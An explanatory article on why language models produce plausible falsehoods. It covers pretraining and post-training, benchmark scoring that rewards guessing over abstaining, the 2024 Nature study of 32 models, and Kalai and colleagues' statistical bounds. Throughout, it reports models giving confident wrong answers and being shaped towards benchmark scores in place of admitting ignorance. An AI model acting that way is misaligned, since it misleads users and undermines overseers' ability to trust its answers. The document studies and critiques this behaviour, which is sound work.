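# Why training and grading push language models from abstention toward plausible errors

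## Answering, abstaining and being wrong: how models are trained and graded

A large language model is a program that writes text a word or a piece of a word at a time, after training on a vast body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look things up. Their answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to be just as fluent. Researchers call a plausible falsehood stated as fact a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by three researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one at Georgia Tech, opens with an example. On 11 May 2025, they gave DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, this prompt: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai, the paper's first author, has a birthday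 in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

The words "if you know" had made it easy for the model to abstain. At most one of the three dates could be right, so even a reader who didn't know the true date could tell that at least two were wrong. The paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind any of them. But someone who asks only once sees a single date and can't detect the inconsistency.

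When a factual question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer because the model is unsure, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of the 2025 paper.

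A wrong answer is usually worse than no answer. Someone who reads "I don't know" loses a few seconds and looks elsewhere, while someone who reads a wrong date such as "15-06" has no reason to look elsewhere and goes on to use it. Wrong answers also make the right ones less useful, because a reader who can't tell them apart has to check both. How much worse a wrong answer is depends on the case. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Sometimes a guess is welcome, such as for a crossword clue or for a bug fix that a test will check a second later.

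Models will still need to abstain sometimes, even as they gain more knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, points out that some questions have no answer a model could find, regardless of its size or how well it searches.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with **pretraining**, in which a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a stretch of text. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, this stage and two shorter follow-ups on selected text took about 47 of the 56 days of training. The result is a base model, which doesn't really answer questions because it treats an instruction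 as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of an almanac. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had received further training, replied to the same words with two sentences on Bush and his terms in office. The pretraining text has no labels marking it true or false, and the model is trained only to predict what text is likely to come next.

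Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with **instruction tuning**. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on much narrower material. For the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million such examples, with other language models writing many of the responses. Because the model learns by imitation, the examples also teach it how to respond to hard questions. If nearly all of them contain an answer, the model learns to answer rather than abstain.

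**Training on human preferences** teaches a model which of two passable responses is better, which imitation cannot do. In the classic method, people read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which response people would pick. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Lambert says preference training mostly changes style, such as tone, format and warmth. He also stresses that the reward is at best an approximation of what people want, and a model can be optimized for it too much. The preferences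 no longer have to come from people. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues built pairs by taking the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, without anyone comparing the two.

When a program can check a task's result, developers can use **reinforcement learning on checkable answers** (the literature says "verifiable rewards"), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 rule compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" doesn't match, so it earns the same 0 as a wrong number. Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage on roughly 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, precise instruction-following, and general chat, where another language model supplied a score between 0 and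 1. This is the newest training stage, and it is growing. By Lambert's account, post-training used only about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, and the share at leading developers has risen since.

### Tests, rankings and calibration

Developers check whether training worked by running **benchmarks**, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of grading the responses. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, including one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores, and a high rank helps developers advertise their models.

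Benchmark scores influence how models are developed. Ettinger and colleagues trained several candidate versions of Olmo 3 with different settings and picked the most promising by their results on a suite of benchmarks, along with some informal questions they call "vibe tests". Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A grading rule can therefore shape a model that never trained on the benchmark's questions. The most common rule is binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one.

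**Calibration** is agreement between probabilities and results. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A language model's probability for an answer may be written in its output or implied by how heavily the model weights each possible answer. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions right after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

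A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gets every question wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each answer, it is perfectly calibrated; Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. Calibration doesn't guarantee abstention either. Asked for a birthday it doesn't know, a model might sensibly give 15-06 a one in 365 chance of being right and still answer 15-06. Calibration gives a model the information it needs to abstain in the right places, but whether it does so depends on how training has taught it to use that information.

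### Three ways to score the same responses

Once there are three outcomes, there is more than one reasonable way to boil them down to a number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, report three. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate looks only at the questions it did not get right, and gives the share of those on which it produced a wrong answer. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. With *c* correct, *w* wrong and *a* abstentions:

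$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+w+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-w}{c+w+a}$$

(The benchmark also has a class for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. They count in the denominators and nowhere else.)

Take two invented models and 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
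|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 12 | 48 | 40% | 12/60 = 20% | +28 |
| Model B | 44 | 50 | 6 | 44% | 50/56 = 89% | −6 |

B wins on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but A wins by a wide margin on the other two measures. B attempted 42 more questions than A and got four more right and 38 more wrong, so about one in ten of its extra answers was right. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. That weighting is debatable, but the ranking of these two models hardly depends on it. A comes out ahead whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 4/38 of a point, or about a tenth.

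Real models can differ just as much. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. o4-mini is more accurate, but its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right) is 97%, against 25% for GPT-5-mini, and its net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) is −56, against −5.

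Each of the three numbers can mislead when read alone. A model with 90 right answers, nine wrong and one abstention has a hallucination rate of 90%, although it gives wrong answers less often than model A does. A model that abstained from everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which, as Jackson and colleagues concede, would have put it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. No real model came close to this; even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. OpenAI also defines the term differently, using "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 12% for A and 50% for B.

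Models have improved much on this test. In late 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

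### Not knowing and not helping

A model may also decline because a request is dangerous. It may well have the chemistry for a nerve agent, for example, and withhold it when asked. This differs from abstaining on a question such as a stranger's birthday, where the model has no answer to withhold. Both responses can read "I can't help with that", and Artificial Analysis uses "refusing" to mean abstaining. But refusing is meant to prevent harm and abstaining to prevent errors, and developers can train them separately. Ettinger and colleagues list about 90,000 prompts, some 4% of the total, under a separate safety heading among the instruction-tuning examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model. The same round of training could make a model stricter about weapons and more willing to invent birthdays.

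Abstention here means that a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. Studies don't always separate this from other kinds of non-answer. A 2024 study in *Nature* found that larger and instruction-tuned models left fewer questions unanswered and got more of them wrong, but it measured avoidance, a broader category that includes refusals and off-topic text as well as "I don't know".

Models A and B could have started as the same base model. They might know nearly the same things and differ mainly in what they do when they don't know an answer. Which steps in training and grading push a model from A's behavior towards B's, and what kind of scoring would push it back?

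## The 2024 finding: larger and instruction-tuned models avoid less and err more

Real models have already shifted from model A's behaviour towards model B's. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2024) compared 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. The larger and more heavily tuned models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, but they also got more questions right.

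Researchers already knew that larger models are right more often. Zhou and colleagues counted non-answers separately from wrong answers, so they could also see how often a model avoided a question and how often it got one wrong.

### Models, questions and marking

Ten of the models came from OpenAI. The smallest was GPT-3 ada, with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually counted to measure its size), and the most recent were two 2023 builds of GPT-4. Ten more were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research collaboration. Seventeen of the 32 were base models, and the other 15 had gone through post-training. Of these, the BLOOM models received only instruction tuning, the LLaMA models were trained on human preferences and for safety, and the GPT models went through a succession of methods.

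The models answered five sets of questions:

| Task set | Questions | Example | Expected human failure on the example | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | 24427 + 7120 | 35% | More carrying |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50% | More letters |
| City geography | 2,341 | Largest city less than 98 km from Altea | 93% | A more obscure city |
| Science | 1,544 | What shining a light through a diamond can do (multiple choice) | 37% | People's own difficulty ratings |
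| Text transformations | 730 | Pull the domain out of an email address | 39% | Longer texts and bigger changes |

The failure percentages come from a survey in which paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific judged how hard the questions were. Zhou and colleagues used these judgements to put all five sets on one scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50, as for "ngiotuq" ("quoting"), means that people expect an average person to fail half the time. Most participants weren't experts, which the paper lists as a limitation. Questions in some sets also bunch near the top of the scale. All three geography examples in the paper score above 91, so most people might get even an "easy" geography question wrong.

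Zhou and colleagues put each question to the models in 15 phrasings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and web pages. Wording can affect whether a model answers correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a user gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a right one to "3913 + 92 =". The models ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. They also ran without a system prompt (instructions that a developer puts before the user's question), so they had no developer instructions permitting them to decline.

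All this produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so simple programs sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant by matching patterns in the text. Avoidant responses included admissions such as "I'm afraid I can't do that", ethical refusals, hedges without an answer, and stray text that nobody could read as an answer. The interpretation of the study depends heavily on how much of the avoidance was stray text.

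### Avoidance fell and errors took its place

The change was largest in the GPT series. Avoidance fell sharply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022, and wrong answers increasingly took its place. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA and BLOOM models changed in the same direction, but less.

Correct answers also increased in all three families, but not to a level that a user could rely on, except that GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right in any task set, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo came mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted in 2022 that the mismatch between what people find hard and what models find hard might shrink over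 time. The lead researchers' university, Universitat Politècnica de València, quotes his prediction in its press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024) and says the study shows otherwise.

To see what models do when they don't produce the right answer, Zhou and colleagues divided the incorrect responses (*i*) by all the avoidant (*a*) and incorrect ones:

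$$\frac{i}{a+i}$$

This measure is the hallucination rate with avoidance in place of abstention. The paper calls models with a high value "ultracrepidarian", an old word for people who give opinions on matters they know nothing about. The value rose strongly with the amount of computing used to train a model.

That rise alone doesn't show that larger models give more wrong answers, because the ratio can go up even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. Suppose a small model gets 10 questions out of 100 right, avoids 60 and gets 30 wrong, while a larger one gets 40 right, avoids 30 and gets 30 wrong. The ratio rises from a third (30/90) to a half (30/60), although the larger model is plainly better. But Zhou and colleagues also measured wrong answers as a share of all responses. Among base models, this share grew considerably with scale. Among tuned models, it started much higher and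 didn't fall as the models grew.

Avoidance also hardly rose with difficulty. A model can do with very little avoidance if it avoids the questions it would otherwise get wrong, which are mostly the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues found a few weak correlations between avoidance and difficulty, for instance in the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while the questions kept getting harder. It rarely rose faster than the errors did. In the press release, first author Lexin Zhou contrasts this with people, who tend to hold back when a problem is beyond them.

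This seems more serious than the overall drop in avoidance. If the models had avoided fewer questions but those were still mostly the hard ones, users would have had some protection where they needed it most.

### Separating size from tuning

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 ada in size, training data and tuning, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. The BLOOM and LLaMA families allow a cleaner test. They include nine pairs, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA-2, in which the base and tuned models have the same size and pretraining.

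BLOOMz-7b is BLOOM-7b with added instruction tuning. The base model was trained on 350 billion tokens, and the tuning added about 4 billion more, covering many different tasks. If the two models behave differently, tuning is the likely reason. Comparing BLOOM-560m with BLOOM-176b shows the effect of size, since neither was tuned but training the larger one took about 300 times as much computing.

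Tuned models avoided answering much less often than base models and gave many more wrong answers. BLOOM showed this effect after tuning that added little more than 1% to its training text. Even without tuning, larger models gave more right answers and more wrong ones than smaller models. The GPT series is consistent with these findings. GPT-3 davinci and text-davinci-003 both have 175 billion parameters, but only text-davinci-003 was tuned.

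The pairs can't show which part of tuning caused the gap. BLOOMz had instruction tuning and no safety training, while the LLaMA-2 chat models had training on human preferences and several kinds of safety training. The two models in the largest BLOOM pair were also run differently. Zhou and colleagues ran BLOOMz-176b in compressed form on their own machines and used BLOOM-176b through an outside service, but one mismatch in nine pairs is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

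The effect of size may be weak evidence about abstention in the strict sense. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested how models handle unanswerable questions across 20 datasets and found that abstention barely changed as models got bigger. Its questions differ from the sums and anagrams of the *Nature* study, so the two results don't conflict. But the contrast fits the idea that larger base models mostly got better at producing something that looks like an answer.

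### How often people accepted wrong answers

Wrong answers do less harm if people catch them. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The most important error was marking a wrong output as correct.

Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that, in most cases, participants mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for correct ones. SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024), a technology news story, gives the figures as 10% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones.

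Zhou and colleagues also found that people caught errors reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. It is easy to see whether "quoting" uses the same letters as "ngiotuq", but checking which is the largest city within 98 km of Altea takes time and a map. For geography, science and text transformations, people missed too many errors at every level of difficulty for the models to be safe to use.

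Participants could tell which questions were hard, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the answers, and they often accepted wrong ones even though they could have chosen "unsure". As questions got harder, the models made more errors, but how often they avoided answering and how often participants rejected their answers barely increased.

Engadget quotes José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, as concluding, "Humans are not able to supervise these models." The survey doesn't support so broad a claim. The participants earned £9 an hour and were mostly not experts, and a chemist would surely have caught more of the chemistry errors. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so non-experts are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary users.

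### What kind of avoidance disappeared

The study doesn't support the story of lost honesty that much of the press drew from it. In the Euronews article *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, for example, Desmarais (2024) wrote that earlier models would say they couldn't find the answer or needed more information, whereas new ones were more likely to guess.

According to Zhou and colleagues, base models tended to avoid questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer. For example, a base model given a sum might write another exercise. A program that sorts responses will mark this as avoidance, even though the response contains no admission of ignorance.

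The results on phrasing support the same conclusion. GPT-3 davinci and the base LLaMA models could answer some easy questions only when they were worded in certain ways, so failing to answer another wording didn't show that the models lacked the knowledge. Tuning made the GPT models and the LLaMA chat models much less sensitive to wording. Some of the drop in avoidance is therefore an improvement, because the tuned models follow instructions better and reply with stray text less often.

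Explicit admissions of ignorance seem to have become a larger part of what avoidance remained. When tuned models avoided a question, they were more likely than base models to say that they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues welcome this shift, but they found it inconsistent and too small to make up for the general drop. (A growing share of a shrinking total can still amount to very few admissions.)

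So the early models rarely gave honest statements that they couldn't answer, but their failures were easy to recognize, which served as a crude safeguard. Anyone can spot a paragraph of unrelated text, whereas the second human study found that people often miss an error such as the wrong city name. The models did become less reliable in the practical sense that their failures became harder to notice.

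Mike Hicks, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow who was not involved in the study, according to Futurism, called the newer models' behaviour "bullshitting". "It's getting better at pretending to be knowledgeable," he told *Nature*. The label suits fluent answers that a model gives whether or not it has anything to base them on. But the improvement he describes is largely that the models answer more questions, which produced more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

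That was a good trade if wrong answers carry no penalty. Zhou and colleagues prefer to measure prudence, the share of responses that are correct or avoidant, and the tuned models do worse on it. But prudence doesn't penalize a failure to answer, so a model that produced only gibberish would score 100%. Some of the early models' good prudence scores must come from such gibberish.

The choice of tasks also affects how many errors appear when a model avoids less. When a model that used to produce stray text starts answering everything, many of its new answers will be guesses. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a science question with four options, but almost never on the sum of two 60-digit numbers, so a model that can't do long additions and stops avoiding them will gain almost nothing but errors on them.

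### Reactions and newer models

Outside experts mostly praised the work but worried about its age. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from four academics on the day of publication. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper rigorous and expected it to cause controversy. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, at the same university, objected to some of the tasks. He said that anagrams, additions and city geography are particularly difficult for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for them. His objection is fair regarding how often users would meet these errors, but it matters less for the finding on avoidance, because a model ought to decline tasks it does badly.

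Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* received the paper in June 2023 and took more than a year to publish it. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1, and Meta had released Llama 3. He thought the conclusions would probably apply to GPT-4o and Llama 3, whose developers had used much the same methods as for earlier models. He was less sure about o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. When he tried the paper's example prompts by hand on o1-preview, an early version, it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

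Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also tried newer models and became more pessimistic. They collected dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in an online document. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In others, the o1 models spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds on a very hard problem, then gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining.

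These are anecdotes, as Zhou and colleagues say. The examples of failure to decline come from the hardest 1% of tasks, and the document doesn't count how often the models went wrong. The examples show that reasoning models could still answer when they should have declined, but not whether they did so more or less often than GPT-4. Haya Coll's check has the same weakness, and he used the paper's own examples instead of its hardest tasks, so both accounts could easily be true.

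The *Nature* study is best read as a record of older models. Its newest models date from 2023, and it excluded models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques or outside tools. A model with a calculator doesn't need to guess the answer to a long sum. The low hallucination rates that some models reached on AA-Omniscience in 2026 also show that large, tuned models can still abstain.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the trend came from developers aiming for high benchmark scores and assistants that always seem diligent, and they did not claim it was inevitable. They proposed that models for medicine and other critical fields have a built-in option to decline to answer. Engadget doubted that companies would do this, because a chatbot that often says "I don't know" would look less advanced and bring in less money.

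Moros-Daval, one of the co-authors, has since worked on adding that option from outside the model. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a method that estimates the model's confidence in each answer and replaces any answer below a set threshold with "I don't know". With a threshold of 80%, for example, an answer with 70% confidence is replaced. Moros-Daval has tried a range of thresholds on a LLaMA model doing simple arithmetic. The aim is to choose thresholds with difficulty in mind, so that on easy questions, where people are least likely to expect a mistake, users get either a right answer or "I don't know".

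## Why next-word prediction produces plausible errors

In the *Nature* study, larger base models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones before any tuning, so part of the problem must start in pretraining. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to error-free text will still make errors.

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a special case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). One of their examples is a post about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. The web is full of posts like this, so a model that predicts text well has to treat new ones as likely. But if it generates such a post from the same probabilities, the resulting combination of name, dish and restaurant will almost certainly be false.

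Kalai and colleagues think that, statistically, writing one word at a time does little to explain plausible errors. It does force a model to produce some date after "Adam Kalai was born on", whether or not it has the right one. But multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole text, so a next-word predictor is also a probability distribution over whole texts. Their proof uses only that distribution, so it would apply just as well to a model that wrote in some other order.

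### Using a language model to judge answers

The proof compares writing valid text with recognizing it. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. For birthday claims in a fixed format, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid.

Kalai and colleagues then define a yes-or-no test called "Is-It-Valid", in which the test-taker labels each text as valid or as an error. Half the texts come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. Some texts are easy to label, such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?" Others, such as a claim that Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29, can only be guessed without the relevant fact.

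Language models are not trained for this test, but any of them can be used for it because a language model gives every text a probability. A text gets the label "valid" if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. The threshold is the chance of picking one particular error when choosing at random from all possible errors.

The theorem links the model's score on this test to its behaviour as a writer:

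$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that it mislabels a test item.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Let *T* be the set of texts above the threshold. Then δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts in *T* and how often they occur in the training source, or $|\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, with $\hat p$ for the model and *p* for the source.

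The proof covers the two ways to mislabel an item. In one, the model gives an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. Errors make up half the test in equal shares, so this error accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The model generates the error with more than twice that probability, so errors above the threshold add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model can also give a valid text too little probability. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. Real text makes up half the test, so these items are 15% of it. A model with δ = 0 also puts 30% of its own writing below the threshold, but little of that can be valid, because each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and all of them together have at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest of the 30% must be errors, so the model's error rate is again at least about twice the 15%.

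A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has to give a date, has no information, and assigns each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date as an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

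### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes an error, and the bound allows for this through δ. If 10% of the training source consists of "I don't know", the always-abstaining model labels that one response valid and everything else an error, so it mislabels the other 90% of real text, which is 45% of the test. Twice 45% is 90%. The model writes "I don't know" 100% of the time and the source only 10% of the time, so δ is also 90%, and the two cancel. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, works through this case and others.

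Pretraining would never produce a model that gives zero probability to every date in its training data. It penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that actually came next, and the penalty grows as that probability falls.

Less extreme miscalibration also raises the penalty. Take every text above the threshold, multiply its probability by 1 + α, and then shrink all the probabilities so that they add up to one again. The average penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, becomes

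$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \mathcal{L}(0) + \ln\bigl(1+\alpha\,\hat p(T)\bigr) - p(T)\ln(1+\alpha)$$

and its slope at α = 0 is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, which is δ apart from the sign. If 70% of real text lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's writing does, the slope is −0.1, and a small increase in α lowers the loss. Training works by following such slopes downhill. So if a model is flexible enough to make this one adjustment, training should leave it with a small δ.

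This is a modest requirement, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero, and it would write mostly errors. But real base models seem to be calibrated in a stronger sense. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They put each question to a model many times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their accuracy well, though nobody had trained them for that. The match was unreliable in post-trained models.

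### The singleton rate

How often a base model gets birthdays wrong depends on how many of them never appeared in its training data. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate such quantities, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new, which statisticians call the missing mass. This works because an observation removed at random from the sample would be new to the rest only if it occurred once, so the share of such observations is the probability that the removed one would be new.

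Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate (sr) as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. The denominator counts examples rather than people. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once.

The singletons matter because they indicate how many other people's birthdays are missing from the data, and a model can get the missing ones right only by luck. This doesn't mean that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model could remember both of those one-off birthdays perfectly.

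For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Theorem 3 of the *Nature* paper gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and the 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for luck in which examples happened to get into the training data. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the bound works out as follows:

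| Training examples | Subtract for wrong dates (2/364) | Subtract for sampling luck | Lowest possible error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | No bound (below zero) |

Kalai and colleagues summarize that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays in this case. That is a fair approximation for very large datasets but too strong for small ones. The rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it appears in the training data, where famous people dominate. Someone who mostly asks about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

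A birthday missing from the training data can't influence the model, so the proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement treats it as if it were drawn at random after training. By then the model has already labelled all 365 dates. However it labelled them, a randomly drawn true date makes it wrong on half the test, on average. For unseen birthdays, err_iiv is therefore about one half, and doubling it gives the whole missing mass.

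The supplement also describes a perfectly calibrated learner that nearly meets the bound. It memorizes every date it has seen. For people whose dates it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound of 18% could not be raised much.

More text won't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many long-tailed collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. Copying every document wouldn't help either. It would reduce the singleton rate to zero but add no new birthdays, and the theorem wouldn't apply because it assumes that the examples are independent draws.

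### Why adding "I don't know" to the text doesn't help enough

The theorem already accounts for the possibility that developers add more abstentions to the training text. It assumes that the source responds to each question with "I don't know" with some probability and with the right answer otherwise. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the source does.

Abstentions in text reflect what the writers didn't know, and the writer of an obituary knew the date of birth. When a text is about to give a date, a good predictor also produces a date, even if it has no information about which one is right.

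Suppose developers add another 100 million examples to the 100 million birthday examples, with the same questions in the same proportions, but with "I don't know" as every response. The singleton rate halves to 10%, and a calibrated model abstains about half the time. When it does answer, it is still wrong about as often as before. Abstentions could remove the errors completely only if they occurred on the questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and nothing in ordinary text makes them occur there.

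### Birthdays, capitals, letters and references

The singleton rate for country capitals is close to zero because each capital appears many times in the training data. The theorem therefore gives no useful lower bound on the error rate, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong. Models also make few spelling errors, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn and apply to new sentences.

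Counting letters follows a pattern too, yet models have been bad at it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The word itself contains everything needed to count them, so missing facts can't explain the errors. The model probably miscounted because it received the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts reliably by spelling the word out first. The general bound covers such errors as well, because a model that represents a task badly will misclassify many answers and therefore generate many wrong ones. For example, an older kind of model that uses only the last two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

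The sums and anagrams in the *Nature* study of 32 models follow rules, as letter counting does, so the singleton bound doesn't explain why base models got so many of them wrong.

Invented references are harder to explain statistically. Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited article tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore expected few singletons (titles that appear only once in the training data) and saw no statistical need for models to make up titles, but models have often done so. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles with three different years, all of them wrong.

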